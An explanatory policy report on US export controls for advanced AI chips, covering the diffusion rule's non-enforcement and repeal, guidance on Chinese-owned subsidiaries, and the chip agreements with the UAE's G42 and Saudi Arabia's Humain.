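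At the same meeting, Aaron Woolf of the Semiconductor Industry Association said that companies were unsure which rules applied. Some had heard that they could still use the license exceptions created by the diffusion rule, even though BIS planned to repeal it, and others did not know whether the chip controls of 2022 and 2023 still applied. Woolf also said that the Huawei guidance was hard to follow, because companies that moved otherwise uncontrolled goods often could not tell whether the goods contained one of the Chinese chips.

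The legal position became even less clear on May 12, 2026, when the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, issued *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). GAO concluded that the press release was itself a rule, subject to the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress before they take effect.

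The law firm Pillsbury concluded that the diffusion rule remained legally in effect, since BIS had taken no valid action to excuse companies from it. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, expected GAO's decision to have little practical effect because GAO cannot force BIS to enforce anything. These views are compatible, because an exporter could be violating the regulations and still have no reason to expect a penalty from the current administration.

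### Did Chinese-owned companies abroad still need licenses?

The most serious confusion concerned companies such as the Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese group. Malaysia was not on the 2023 country list, so the subsidiary needed a license only because of the parent-company rule. In January 2025, BIS moved this requirement for data center chips in 3A090.a, such as the H100, into the diffusion rule's worldwide license requirement. This left no gap at first, because the worldwide requirement also covered Chinese-owned buyers in Malaysia. But in May 2025 BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, so a seller could argue that the subsidiary no longer needed a license.

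Under this reading, the subsidiary would have needed a license for the weaker chips in 3A090.b but not for an H100, because BIS had moved the license requirement only for the stronger chips. BIS can hardly have intended that, but in its press release it had told staff not to enforce the diffusion rule and had made no exception for Chinese-owned buyers.

An unsigned paper dated May 29, 2026 made the issue urgent. It circulated in Washington and claimed that "the floodgates have quietly opened", according to a Reuters report in The Star, *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* (2026). On Sunday, May 31, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published guidance saying that Chinese-owned companies abroad still needed licenses. BIS reasoned that this requirement dated from 2023, so the decision not to enforce the diffusion rule had never covered it. The guidance said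 the May 2025 decision applied to the rule's "new compliance requirements", which was narrower than the original order not to enforce the rule. On June 17, BIS added in *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) that the requirement also covered servers and other products containing the chips.

BIS did not require bona fide data center operators to stop using or servicing chips they already had, as long as they otherwise followed the regulations. Without this reprieve, some operators might have faced General Prohibition 10, which BIS had invoked against Huawei's chips. Under that prohibition, anyone who kept chips running while knowing that the seller had shipped them without a required license could also be in violation. BIS pointed companies to its procedure for reporting their own violations, which Mondaq took as a possible sign of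 stricter enforcement.

Critics saw the reprieve as an admission that the government had failed to enforce its export controls. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a think tank, inferred in *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026) that American firms had illicitly sold chips to Chinese subsidiaries. The guidance is consistent with such sales but does not establish that any took place. Trump administration officials disagreed about whether their policy had opened a loophole, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), which summarizes reporting by Bloomberg.

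The number of chips involved is also unclear. Quartz (2026) cites a Reuters source in the chip supply chain who put it in the hundreds of thousands. That would be similar in scale to Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 H100 equivalents smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, but the Reuters figure comes from one unnamed person. Nvidia said the guidance did not affect it, because the Commerce Department had already told it about the license requirement in a letter. If Nvidia complied with the letter, any large flow of chips must have come mainly through server manufacturers and resellers.

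In comments reported by Tom's Hardware (2026), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said a Chinese subsidiary might also order advanced chips directly from the manufacturer TSMC. He noted that BIS had separate rules on how TSMC must check such orders but had not said in the guidance whether it was enforcing them.

BIS could have avoided much of this dispute by publishing a short repeal in May 2025 that restored the 2023 wording. The law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) noted that the diffusion rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in mid-2026.

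### A draft based on order size

*What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, an analysis by the law firm Jenner & Block, discussed several forms the promised replacement could take: stricter worldwide licensing without tiers, controls aimed at smuggling routes in Southeast Asia, and direct agreements with individual governments. The administration began with agreements in the Gulf. In early 2026, the Commerce Department drafted a rule that would have required licenses worldwide, with the review depending on the size of the order.

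Under the draft, orders of up to about 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would have received a light review. Buyers of larger quantities would have needed advance clearance and might have had to accept inspections. At about 200,000 chips, the buyer's government would have had to reach an agreement with the United States that included investment or security pledges. The department presented the draft as a way to make the approach of its Gulf agreements a general policy.

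At 60,000 TPP per GB300, the two thresholds correspond to:

1,000 × 60,000 = 60 million TPP, or about 3,800 H100s

200,000 × 60,000 = 12 billion TPP, or about 758,000 H100s

The lower threshold is more than twice the diffusion rule's annual limit for small orders. The upper threshold is 15 times a middle-tier country's allocation and more than twice the highest ceiling for a national validated end user. The table compares how the two systems would have treated a German company and a Brazilian company, each buying chips for a data center in its own country.

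| Order | Diffusion rule, German buyer | Diffusion rule, Brazilian buyer | Draft of early 2026, either buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 GB300s | No license | No license | License with light review |
| 1,000 GB300s | No license | License, counted toward Brazil's allocation | License with light review |
| 25,000 GB300s | No license | National validated status, or nearly all of a doubled allocation | Advance clearance, possible inspections |
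| 200,000 GB300s | No license | Above the company's limit through 2027 | Agreement between governments |

The draft would have treated Brazil better than the diffusion rule did, at least for large orders, and Germany worse. Poland could no longer have complained that it ranked below Germany, but German companies would have needed licenses for orders that required none under either the 2023 controls or the diffusion rule. Their applications would have added to BIS's workload.

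Order size is a better guide than nationality to how much harm a single diversion could do. Megaspeed, for example, had imported at least 136,000 GPUs. A system based on order size would have flagged orders on that scale wherever the company was based, whereas the country list then in force included neither Malaysia nor Singapore.

But a buyer can change the size of its orders more easily than its country. A smuggler who wanted as much computing power as 100,000 H100s would need about 26,400 GB300s, and could keep each order below 1,000 by using 27 shell companies. The smuggler would have needed 59 companies under the diffusion rule's small-order exception. One advantage of the draft was that BIS would have reviewed each order before shipment, while the diffusion rule required only a certification for most small orders. Even a light review might have exposed a shell company, depending on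 how closely BIS looked at its owners.

With a country allocation, BIS could limit the total computing power of unvetted buyers in a country such as Brazil. Thresholds for each order set no such limit, so many medium-sized purchases could add up to a large national total without requiring an agreement between governments. This would matter little if the aim was to prevent smuggling, but more if the United States wanted to keep most large data centers at home or in a few allied countries.

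For the largest orders, the draft also combined security conditions with commercial ones. Only the security promises, to guard a data center or admit inspectors, make diversion less likely. Investment in the United States may benefit the American economy and give the buyer's government a reason to stay on good terms with Washington, but a rich government could offer it more easily than a poor one with equally secure data centers. Sorting orders by size would therefore have left countries with unequal chances of getting a very large data center, even without formal tiers.

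The Commerce Department withdrew the draft on March 13, 2026. When Rosenbaum and Levitt wrote about the subsidiary guidance in June, there was still no replacement.

### The repeal of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally repealed the diffusion rule as part of a wider rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on publication on November 19, 2026. BIS said in its press release that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the new rule, an unusual statement from the agency that normally writes export controls. Like the diffusion rule, it is an interim final rule, so it applies while BIS collects comments. Morrison Foerster gives January 19, 2027 as the comment deadline.

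BIS removed the worldwide license requirement, restored the one for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, and added license requirements for five countries it considered diversion risks. These changes were closer to the targeted controls Jenner & Block had described than to the draft of early 2026. BIS kept a size threshold only for its new control on remote access.

*Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter, lists the deleted provisions, which include the exception for top-tier buyers, the supplement to the regulations that named the 18 partners, and the exception for small orders. With the worldwide requirement gone, most of the buyers who would have used these exceptions did not need them. A German company can now resell a server to a Polish customer without asking BIS, unless the customer or its parent company is based in an arms-embargoed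 country or Macau, or some other restriction applies.

Gayed also lists the validated end user program for data centers among the deletions. This is doubtful, because the program is older than the diffusion rule. Repealing the rule would remove the universal and national categories and their limits, but would not by itself end the original program.

BIS also repealed the control on model weights. It deleted the classification 4E091, the definition of model weights, and the provision that extended the control to models trained abroad. American developers no longer need a license under 4E091 to give the weights of their most advanced closed models to a company in Brazil or the UAE. The new rule regulates chips and access to them, but has no substitute for the control on weights. If an adversary wants a finished model, this part of the repeal may matter more than the end of the country caps,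 though export licenses never protected much against theft.

BIS kept two parts of the diffusion rule, according to Morrison Foerster, one of which is the license exception for chip manufacturing. The exception probably became more useful with the November rule, since the five added countries include Malaysia and Singapore, which have large chip industries. Without it, a chip sent there for packaging or testing could need a license even before it was sold to a data center.

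The other is the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. An H100 made in Taiwan and shipped to Berlin normally needs no license, but it remains subject to the EAR, so the owner needs a license to sell it later to the Berlin subsidiary of a Chinese company. The worldwide reach also supports the new control on remote access, which applies to data centers in every country. If BIS requires licenses for another country, it already has jurisdiction over the foreign-made chips that companies ship there.

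## The agreement with the United Arab Emirates

After the Commerce Department dropped the diffusion rule in May 2025, the UAE still needed licenses for data center chips under the 2023 controls. The United States and the UAE announced their agreement in Abu Dhabi two days later, but BIS still had to approve each sale. Almost a year passed before an Emirati official reported a first delivery. In July 2026, BIS stopped requiring chip licenses for the UAE government and a short list of companies but kept the requirement for everyone else in the country.

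### Microsoft's 2024 deal with G42

G42, the state-backed AI company in Abu Dhabi, used Chinese suppliers before it turned to American ones. In November 2023, the New York Times reported on the company's ties to Huawei and other Chinese companies, according to *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft's investment* (Lim, 2024). Microsoft announced in April 2024 that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42. By then, G42 had already agreed in negotiations with the US government to divest from China and switch to American technology, according to Bloomberg (2024). The Next Web reports that G42 also removed Huawei equipment from its systems.

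G42 removed Chinese equipment from its buildings because it wanted American chips and Microsoft's investment. BIS can refuse to license chip exports, but it can't order an Emirati company to remove such equipment.

The deal also came with a security contract. Microsoft (2024) calls it an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, although the parties are two companies, Microsoft and G42. Both governments advised on it, and Microsoft consulted members of Congress from both parties. The companies promised to meet or exceed US standards for cybersecurity, physical security, export controls and data protection. They also promised know-your-customer checks to establish who is using the computing power.

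Microsoft was one of the few companies that obtained licenses to export AI chips to the UAE under President Biden. In a later account of its investments there, Microsoft says these licenses let it accumulate the equivalent of 21,500 A100s, the Nvidia chip that preceded the H100. An A100 has a TPP of 4,992, so if Microsoft compared chips by TPP, its stock came to about 107 million TPP, the equivalent of about 6,800 H100s. Microsoft installed these chips in its own data centers, and G42 still had no license to buy large numbers for itself.

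### What the governments promised in May 2025

President Trump visited Abu Dhabi on May 15, 2025. The US Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced a 10-square-mile AI campus with data centers that would eventually draw 5 gigawatts of power. The first data center would draw 1 gigawatt. G42 would build the campus, and American companies would operate the data centers and sell cloud services to the surrounding region. Nearly half the world's population lives within 3,200 kilometers of the UAE.

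The Emirati government promised to prevent chips from being diverted and to work with the United States on stricter know-your-customer checks. The computing power was "reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers". Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, such as Microsoft and Amazon. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025) adds that the data center would meet American security standards and that the two countries would set up a working group within 30 days to monitor progress. The US government also agreed to make it easier for Emirati funds to invest in the United States.

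According to KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*, a Reuters report, the White House announced that, as a further condition, the UAE had committed to invest in, build or finance American data centers "at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE". If the Abu Dhabi campus reached 5 gigawatts, the UAE would have to support at least another 5 gigawatts in the United States. The UAE also promised to bring its national security regulations closer to American ones. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025) presented the agreement alongside other commercial deals and an earlier Emirati pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States.

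The best-known term comes from two unnamed sources, who told Reuters that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year from 2025, possibly until 2030, according to Malay Mail (2025). G42 would receive a fifth of them, or 100,000 a year, and American companies would receive most or all of the rest. Reuters pointed out after the announcement that neither the White House nor the Commerce Department had mentioned such a figure.

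The reported figure of 500,000 chips a year is plausible given the size of the planned campus, but this does not show that the governments agreed to it. Just Security's analysis *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) estimates that 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips would fill a 100-megawatt data center. At that rate, the 5-gigawatt campus would have enough power for 1.75 million chips, and imports of 500,000 a year would fill it in three and a half years.

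The first project on the campus was Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt data center that G42 would build for OpenAI with Oracle, Cisco, Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank. The first 200 megawatts were scheduled for 2026, according to *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (Al Otaiba, 2025).

### A year of waiting for licenses

American companies got their licenses first. In September 2025, the Commerce Department allowed Microsoft to ship GB300s equivalent to another 60,400 A100s, or about 5,000 GB300s by total processing performance. In October, the department approved sales for other American companies operating in the UAE, such as Oracle, but not for G42, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*. G42 responded that it had the security measures to own advanced chips as well as house them.

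Ownership mattered to G42 because a company that only provides the building earns rent but doesn't choose the customers. The US government could supervise an American owner more easily, since that owner had far more to lose in the United States if it broke the rules.

On November 19, 2025, the Commerce Department approved chip sales to G42. Its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allowed the company to buy "the equivalent of up to 35,000" GB300s, and the Saudi company Humain received a parallel approval. Bloomberg Government's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) treats this as a limit on computing power, so G42 could presumably have bought more chips if they were weaker. The approval was about seven times as large as Microsoft's in September, but about a third of the 100,000 chips a year that G42 had reportedly sought.

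Several disputes had slowed the licenses. According to Just Security, the Commerce Department reportedly approved sales only after pressing the UAE to fulfill its investment pledges. The State Department hinted at concerns about transferring sensitive technology, and members of Congress repeated warnings from US intelligence agencies about the UAE's relationship with China. The promise of matching investment had therefore given the United States a reason besides security to hold back chips.

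The November approval required G42 to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which BIS was still discussing with the company when the department announced the approval. G42 (2025) welcomed the decision as a shift from planning to deployment. The Next Web reports that G42 built monitoring to US specifications into its data centers in February 2026. After the two governments' working group met on March 26, the State Department said that G42's compliance system, the Regulated Technology Environment, was already operational, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). The State Department tied continued access to chips to "demonstrable security compliance".

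On May 8, 2026, Yousef Al Otaiba, the Emirati ambassador in Washington, announced that "the first batch of advanced chips has been delivered". The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026) describes the delivery as the first to reach the country, but Microsoft was already running H100s and H200s there. The delivery was probably the first to G42 under the 2025 agreement. Al Otaiba did not say how many chips it included, and Just Security knew of no further delivery to G42 before BIS changed the rules in July.

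### How 35,000 chips compare with the old cap

The UAE's country allocation under the diffusion rule would have been 790 million TPP. At 60,000 TPP per GB300, G42's approval comes to:

35,000 × 60,000 = 2,100,000,000 TPP

2,100,000,000 ÷ 790,000,000 ≈ 2.7

A single approval for one company covered the equivalent of about 132,600 H100s, 2.7 times the whole country's allocation over three years.

This calculation assumes that G42 would use the full approval and that the Commerce Department counted individual processors. Nvidia also uses the name GB300 for a module containing two processors, and counting modules would double the result. But the power estimates support the lower figure. Epoch AI expects the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE to provide as much computing power as 253,000 H100s. Just Security associates 35,000 chips with 100 megawatts, which at the same ratio would provide as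 much as 126,500 H100s. That is within 5 percent of the result above.

The diffusion rule might have been less strict toward G42 than the comparison with the country allocation suggests. As a national validated end user, G42 would have been outside the allocation and could have owned about 26,000 GB300s at the end of 2025 and the full 35,000 from the second quarter of 2026. The first batch under the negotiated agreement arrived in that quarter, so on paper G42 could have obtained chips at least as quickly under the diffusion rule.

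In practice, officials who worried about the company's Chinese ties in 2025 might well have refused it that status. The larger difference was in later years. If the reported 100,000 chips a year for G42 were all GB300s, they would come to 6 billion TPP, more in one year than a national validated end user could have owned in total in 2027.

### What the Iran war did to the data centers

The United States and Israel began their war on Iran on February 28, 2026, more than three months after G42's approval, so the war does not explain why the first chips had been slow to arrive. But it raised doubts about where to put them. Early in March, Iran struck two Amazon data centers in the UAE (Kahn, 2026, *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*). It also hit Amazon's facilities in Bahrain, and again in July after a ceasefire collapsed. Services from the two Emirati sites were still disrupted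 in September, according to Stan (2026), in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*.

In April, the Iranian armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a target. It included a map showing the site next to Al Dhafra Air Base, where American aircraft are stationed. The UAE had planned to concentrate 5 gigawatts of computing power in that one location.

By September, the Emirati government was revising the plan, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times and based on six unnamed people. Stan's summary of the report describes a network of smaller sites across the country in place of the single campus. Planners were considering underground buildings, blast-resistant concrete and air defenses, and wanted to put the most sensitive military computing inside mountains. Reuters could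 not establish whether the government had approved the new plan or how it would affect the cost and schedule.

Spreading out the chips would do little harm to services such as chatbots, since separate data centers can answer different users. It would hinder the training of a single large model more, because training works best when thousands of chips can exchange data quickly. The published 2025 plan emphasized cloud services for the region, so a dispersed network could still serve the plan's main purpose, though it would cost more.

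According to Just Security, companies in the UAE needed about 22 months before the war to bring a 100-megawatt data center online, slightly less than the two years typical in the United States. It estimates that a data center in the UAE would probably earn less than one in the United States if the war caused a six-month delay, raised construction costs other than computing equipment by 10 percent, and added war insurance costing 0.5 percent of the investment each year. The war could also make recruitment harder, since only about 15 percent of the UAE's AI specialists were educated in the country.

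Construction continued anyway. G42's data center subsidiary Khazna has finished the two buildings for the campus's first 200 megawatts and begun commissioning them, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. This is close to Epoch AI's projection, based on the state of construction in November 2025, that both buildings would be operating by December 2026. Khazna is also preparing the next phase on the same campus, so the government does not seem to have abandoned the original site. In September, local investors were still willing to fund Gulf data centers, while some foreign investors preferred to wait, according to Bloomberg's *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war* (2026).

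### The rule of July 2026

The war also brought the UAE closer to the United States. On July 10, 2026, BIS gave the UAE a new status under the EAR. The rule, published in the Federal Register four days later as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, covers military goods and satellites as well as AI chips.

BIS first removed the UAE from groups D:3 and D:4, which list countries that raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons and about missiles. Goods that needed a license because of these concerns still need one, but exporters can now use more license exceptions. Before the change, for example, a manufacturer that wanted to display a drone subject to missile controls at an Emirati trade fair could not use the exception for temporary exports. BIS also lifted some restrictions on supplying missile and drone programs in the UAE and on Americans who work on them.

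BIS then added the UAE to A:5, the most trusted group, although the UAE belongs to none of the four international export control arrangements in BIS's table of country groups. A license exception called Strategic Trade Authorization is available for most A:5 countries and covers many sensitive goods, including some military items. In the UAE, it applies only to recipients that BIS has approved.

These two changes would normally have ended the license requirement for AI chips, which had covered the UAE only because it was in D:4. BIS therefore wrote separate provisions to keep the requirement. For the weaker chips in 3A090.b, it added the UAE to the regulation by name. For data center chips in 3A090.a, it relied on the worldwide license requirement of the diffusion rule, which it had promised not to enforce.

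Finally, BIS exempted certain recipients from the chip requirement. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) explains that these recipients need neither a license nor a license exception. The table shows how the rule treats different recipients in the UAE.

| Recipient | Advanced AI chips | Strategic Trade Authorization |
|---|---|---|
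| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No license | Available |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No license | Available |
| G42 and its cloud company Core42 | No license until April 6, 2027 | Not available |
| MGX | License, with favorable review | Not available |
| Other companies | License | Not available unless BIS approves them |

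The exemption applies only if the final recipient and all end users are approved. An exporter can now send a server with eight H100s to an Emirati ministry without a license. It still needs a license to send the same server to a state-owned oil company, because BIS excluded state-owned corporations from the exemption for government agencies. Contractors working for those agencies don't qualify either. Exports to an approved recipient can still require a license under the separate controls on prohibited users and uses.

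MGX, an Abu Dhabi firm that invests in AI, received less favorable treatment than G42. BIS said it "intends to favorably review" applications involving MGX for exports of semiconductors and servers to the UAE. BIS must still decide on each application and can attach conditions.

Some news coverage overstated the rule by describing advanced chips as license-free for the whole UAE, as the law firm Squire Patton Boggs notes in its summary, *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE*. But Just Security is right that the change was very large for G42, which can now buy as many chips as it can afford without the security conditions that the Commerce Department attached to earlier licenses. The rule sets no limit on total processing performance (TPP) for any approved company.

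BIS expected the rule to eliminate only about 50 license applications a year, saving a total of $950 in paperwork costs. The number of applications is a poor measure of how many chips are involved, since the November 2025 approval covered 35,000 GB300s for one company.

Other companies in the UAE can ask to join the list. The secretary of commerce decides within 30 days, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The rule does not require the secretary to consult the Departments of Defense and Energy, which could have blocked applications for validated end user status.

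### Why BIS made the change

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave the war with Iran as one of its reasons for easing export controls on the UAE. Its *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites the country's status as a Major Defense Partner, which the United States granted in September 2024, and its support for American security interests, "including Operation Epic Fury", the US campaign against Iran. In the rule, BIS says that the UAE played a key role in advancing American interests during that operation. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war* describes chip access as a reward for military aid. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, also notes the UAE's growing role in American strategy toward Iran and the revenue US technology companies could earn.

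BIS gave commercial reasons as well. The UAE is the largest US trading partner in the Middle East, and BIS values its investment in the United States at more than $1 trillion. The Emirati government also reaffirmed its promise to match its own data centers with investment in American ones.

Only some of the official reasons concern whether chips might reach China. BIS praised the UAE's export control system and said a BIS export control officer in the country worked with local authorities. It also acknowledged that smugglers might try to exploit the country's ports and trading companies. Help against Iran may justify a closer military partnership, but it is weak evidence that a data center operator in Abu Dhabi will check its customers carefully.

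According to Just Security, the UAE made no new security commitments and no visible concessions on its relations with China or Russia. Just Security also points to financial ties between G42's royal owner and the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. However, the UAE had already removed Chinese equipment from G42 and accepted American monitoring before the July rule. The main new concession was a reported promise by Emirati officials that G42 would become an American company with mostly American investors.

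The approvals for G42 and Core42 expire automatically on April 6, 2027, unless BIS announces otherwise. If the two have not become "U.S. companies" by then, as promised, they must apply to stay on the list. The rule does not define "U.S. company," so it is unclear whether a majority of American shareholders would be enough or whether G42 would also have to move its headquarters.

In September 2026, G42 executives held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by The Next Web. A sale would give the US government more direct authority over G42, but the UAE would lose control of the company it built as its national AI champion. As with the diffusion rule's headquarters test, G42's access to chips now depends partly on its nationality.

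## The agreement with Saudi Arabia

The Commerce Department approved equal quantities of chips for Saudi Arabia and the UAE on the same day in November 2025. But Saudi Arabia has not received exemptions comparable to those the UAE got in July 2026, so new orders of data center chips for the kingdom still need a license, even if the buyer is American.

### The plans of May 2025

The main Saudi buyer is Humain, an AI company owned by the Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. It launched in May 2025, when President Trump visited Riyadh. Nvidia announced that Humain would build data centers with up to 500 megawatts of capacity over five years, using several hundred thousand of Nvidia's most advanced GPUs. The first phase would be a supercomputer with 18,000 GB300s. AMD also signed a $10 billion deal with Humain, according to RCR Wireless' *Humain to launch DCs with US chips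 in early 2026*.

These were company plans, and Humain did not yet have a US license to carry them out. Even the first phase would have been too large for the country allocation under the diffusion rule:

18,000 × 60,000 = 1,080,000,000 TPP

That is 1.4 times the allocation of 790 million TPP. Saudi Arabia needed licenses under the 2023 controls even without the diffusion rule. By August, Humain had begun building data centers in Riyadh and Dammam. Saudi regulators had approved its purchase of 18,000 Nvidia chips, but the US government had not, according to Capacity's *How Humain plans to use US chips* (2025).

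### What the governments signed in November 2025

Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman visited Washington that November. On November 18, the White House announced that the two countries had signed a memorandum of understanding on AI. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the visit, the memorandum gives the kingdom access to leading American systems while "protecting U.S. technology from foreign influence". The White House did not specify which countries or suppliers it meant by "foreign influence".

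The next day, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and the Saudi foreign minister, Prince Faisal bin Farhan, signed a Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership. According to their *Joint Statement* (2025), it covers the supply of advanced semiconductors, as well as data centers, AI applications and investment. The statement gives no quantities, delivery dates or security conditions.

On the same day, the Commerce Department allowed Humain, like G42, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. Reuters estimated that that many chips would cost about $1 billion. The approval was large enough to cover the planned 18,000-chip supercomputer.

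Like G42, Humain had to meet security and reporting requirements. The US Department of Commerce said that BIS would monitor compliance but did not list the requirements. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a think tank, urged the department in January 2026 to publish them so that chipmakers and data center operators would know what to expect. He also wanted a defined period between approval and delivery, because chips lose much of their value once a newer generation arrives.

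### Projects larger than the license

Humain announced much larger projects during the crown prince's visit:

- up to 600,000 Nvidia GPUs over three years, in Saudi Arabia and the United States, as Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to deploy 600,000 NVIDIA GPUs across KSA, USA* reports
- up to 150,000 AI chips in a data center with Amazon, including GB300s and Amazon's own Trainium chips, according to Amazon's *AWS and HUMAIN expand partnership with NVIDIA AI infrastructure* (2025)
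- a data center of more than 500 megawatts in Saudi Arabia with Elon Musk's company xAI, which Humain announced in *HUMAIN expands strategic partnership with NVIDIA*

The projects may overlap, so their totals can't simply be added. The approval covered only 6 percent of the 600,000 GPUs, but it covered a larger share of those that needed export licenses, since Humain would not need licenses for the chips it installed in the United States.

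The xAI data center is a better comparison because it would be in Saudi Arabia. A 500-megawatt site would need 175,000 chips at Just Security's estimate of 35,000 per 100 megawatts, or about 250,000 at Soliman's estimate of about 500,000 per gigawatt. The project would therefore need five to seven times as many chips as the Commerce Department had approved for Humain.

In *Firmer Details Emerge on U.S.-Gulf AI Cooperation*, Robert Mogielnicki of the Arab Gulf States Institute, another think tank, asked whether the first approval was small because the governments had privately agreed on a longer schedule of exports or because the United States wanted to preserve its leverage.

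### What Saudi Arabia offered in return

The Saudi commitments range from signed agreements to a promise that Humain's chief executive made in an interview.

| Commitment | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| $600 billion of investment in the United States | May 2025 | Announced |
| Increase to almost $1 trillion | November 2025 | Announced |
| Memorandum of understanding on AI | November 2025 | Signed |
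| Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership | November 2025 | Signed |
| No purchases of Huawei equipment by Humain | October 2025 | Reported, from an interview |

The White House's May *Fact Sheet* (2025) links the original $600 billion to energy security, defense, technology and infrastructure. By November, the wider set of deals included F-35 fighter jets, nearly 300 tanks and cooperation on nuclear energy. Chips worth about $1 billion were a small part of this exchange, and the White House did not make them conditional on any particular Saudi investment.

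The UAE made a more specific promise, to support American data centers at least as large and powerful as its own. Humain's plan to put some of its 600,000 GPUs in the United States would have a similar effect, but it is a company's plan and not a government's commitment.

Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, said in October 2025 that the company had given American officials detailed guarantees. One was that Humain would not buy equipment from Huawei, which Amin said he would never do, according to Bloomberg's *Saudi AI Chief Vows to Avoid Huawei Tech* (2025).

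Amin was speaking only for Humain. In June 2026, the technology arm of Saudi Arabia's National Housing Company signed partnership agreements with the Chinese companies Huawei, Lenovo and ByteDance in Shenzhen, during an official visit by the Saudi housing minister (Arab News, *Saudi NHC Innovation signs AI, smart-city partnerships with Huawei, Lenovo and ByteDance*, 2026). Three months later, Saudi Arabia chose the Chinese developer MiniMax for an Arabic AI model, according to Al-Monitor's *Saudi Arabia taps China’s MiniMax for Arabic AI model* (2026). *Chinese tech firms deepen ties in Saudi Arabia* (Warner, 2026) reports that Chinese robotaxis and factories are also coming to the kingdom.

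None of this breaks Amin's promise, which covers only Humain, so other state-owned companies can still work with Huawei. The best-known Emirati concession was also limited to one company, G42, but it required G42 to remove Chinese equipment it already owned, while Humain, as a new company, only had to avoid buying any.

### How many chips have arrived?

Humain received at least some Blackwell chips in December 2025, according to Just Security. By September 2026, its cloud service was serving Saudi government agencies and businesses on Nvidia's B300 systems, which belong to the same generation as the GB300. TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle* (2026) reports that Humain was also running AMD's MI355X chips. These accounts give no quantities, so the number of chips in the kingdom remains unknown.

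The total number of chips licensed for Saudi Arabia is also uncertain. The US government has publicly confirmed 35,000 for Humain, but the total for the kingdom could be higher. AMD needed a license too, because the MI355X is far above the threshold for data center chips in 3A090.a. Its chips may count toward Humain's approval, which the Commerce Department expressed in GB300 equivalents, or BIS may have licensed them separately. American companies in Saudi Arabia may also have their own licenses. Hancock (2026) still used the 35,000 figure in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*, a year after the approval.

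In October 2026, Humain announced another expansion with Nvidia that will add about 27,000 GPUs and draw up to 84 megawatts. It will start with Blackwell Ultra chips, the generation that includes the GB300, in the last quarter of 2026 and add Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin systems in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). An unnamed American customer will get 50 of the 84 megawatts, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). That is about 16,000 GPUs if each draws the same power.

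Humain may need another license to finish this expansion. If the original 18,000-chip supercomputer counts toward the approval, 17,000 GB300s remain, 10,000 fewer than the new plan requires. The approval is measured in GB300 equivalents, so each of the more powerful Vera Rubin chips would count as more than one GB300.

Humain faces obstacles besides export licenses. It had planned to open its first data centers in Riyadh and Dammam in the second quarter of 2026, each with up to 100 megawatts at first. At full initial capacity, they could hold about 70,000 chips, twice the approved number. Just Security reports that in May 2026, Humain executives described ambitious plans on a Saudi podcast but gave few specifics. It also sees signs of weaker regional demand for high-end chips, and notes that Saudi officials had begun to emphasize applications over training new models even before the Iran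 war.

Construction is continuing on larger sites. Humain and the developer DataVolt have started building the first 100 megawatts of a planned 1.5-gigawatt campus on the Red Sea coast, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026) reports that AMD, Cisco and Humain plan to add up to 250 megawatts from 2027 through a joint venture with a target of 1 gigawatt by 2030.

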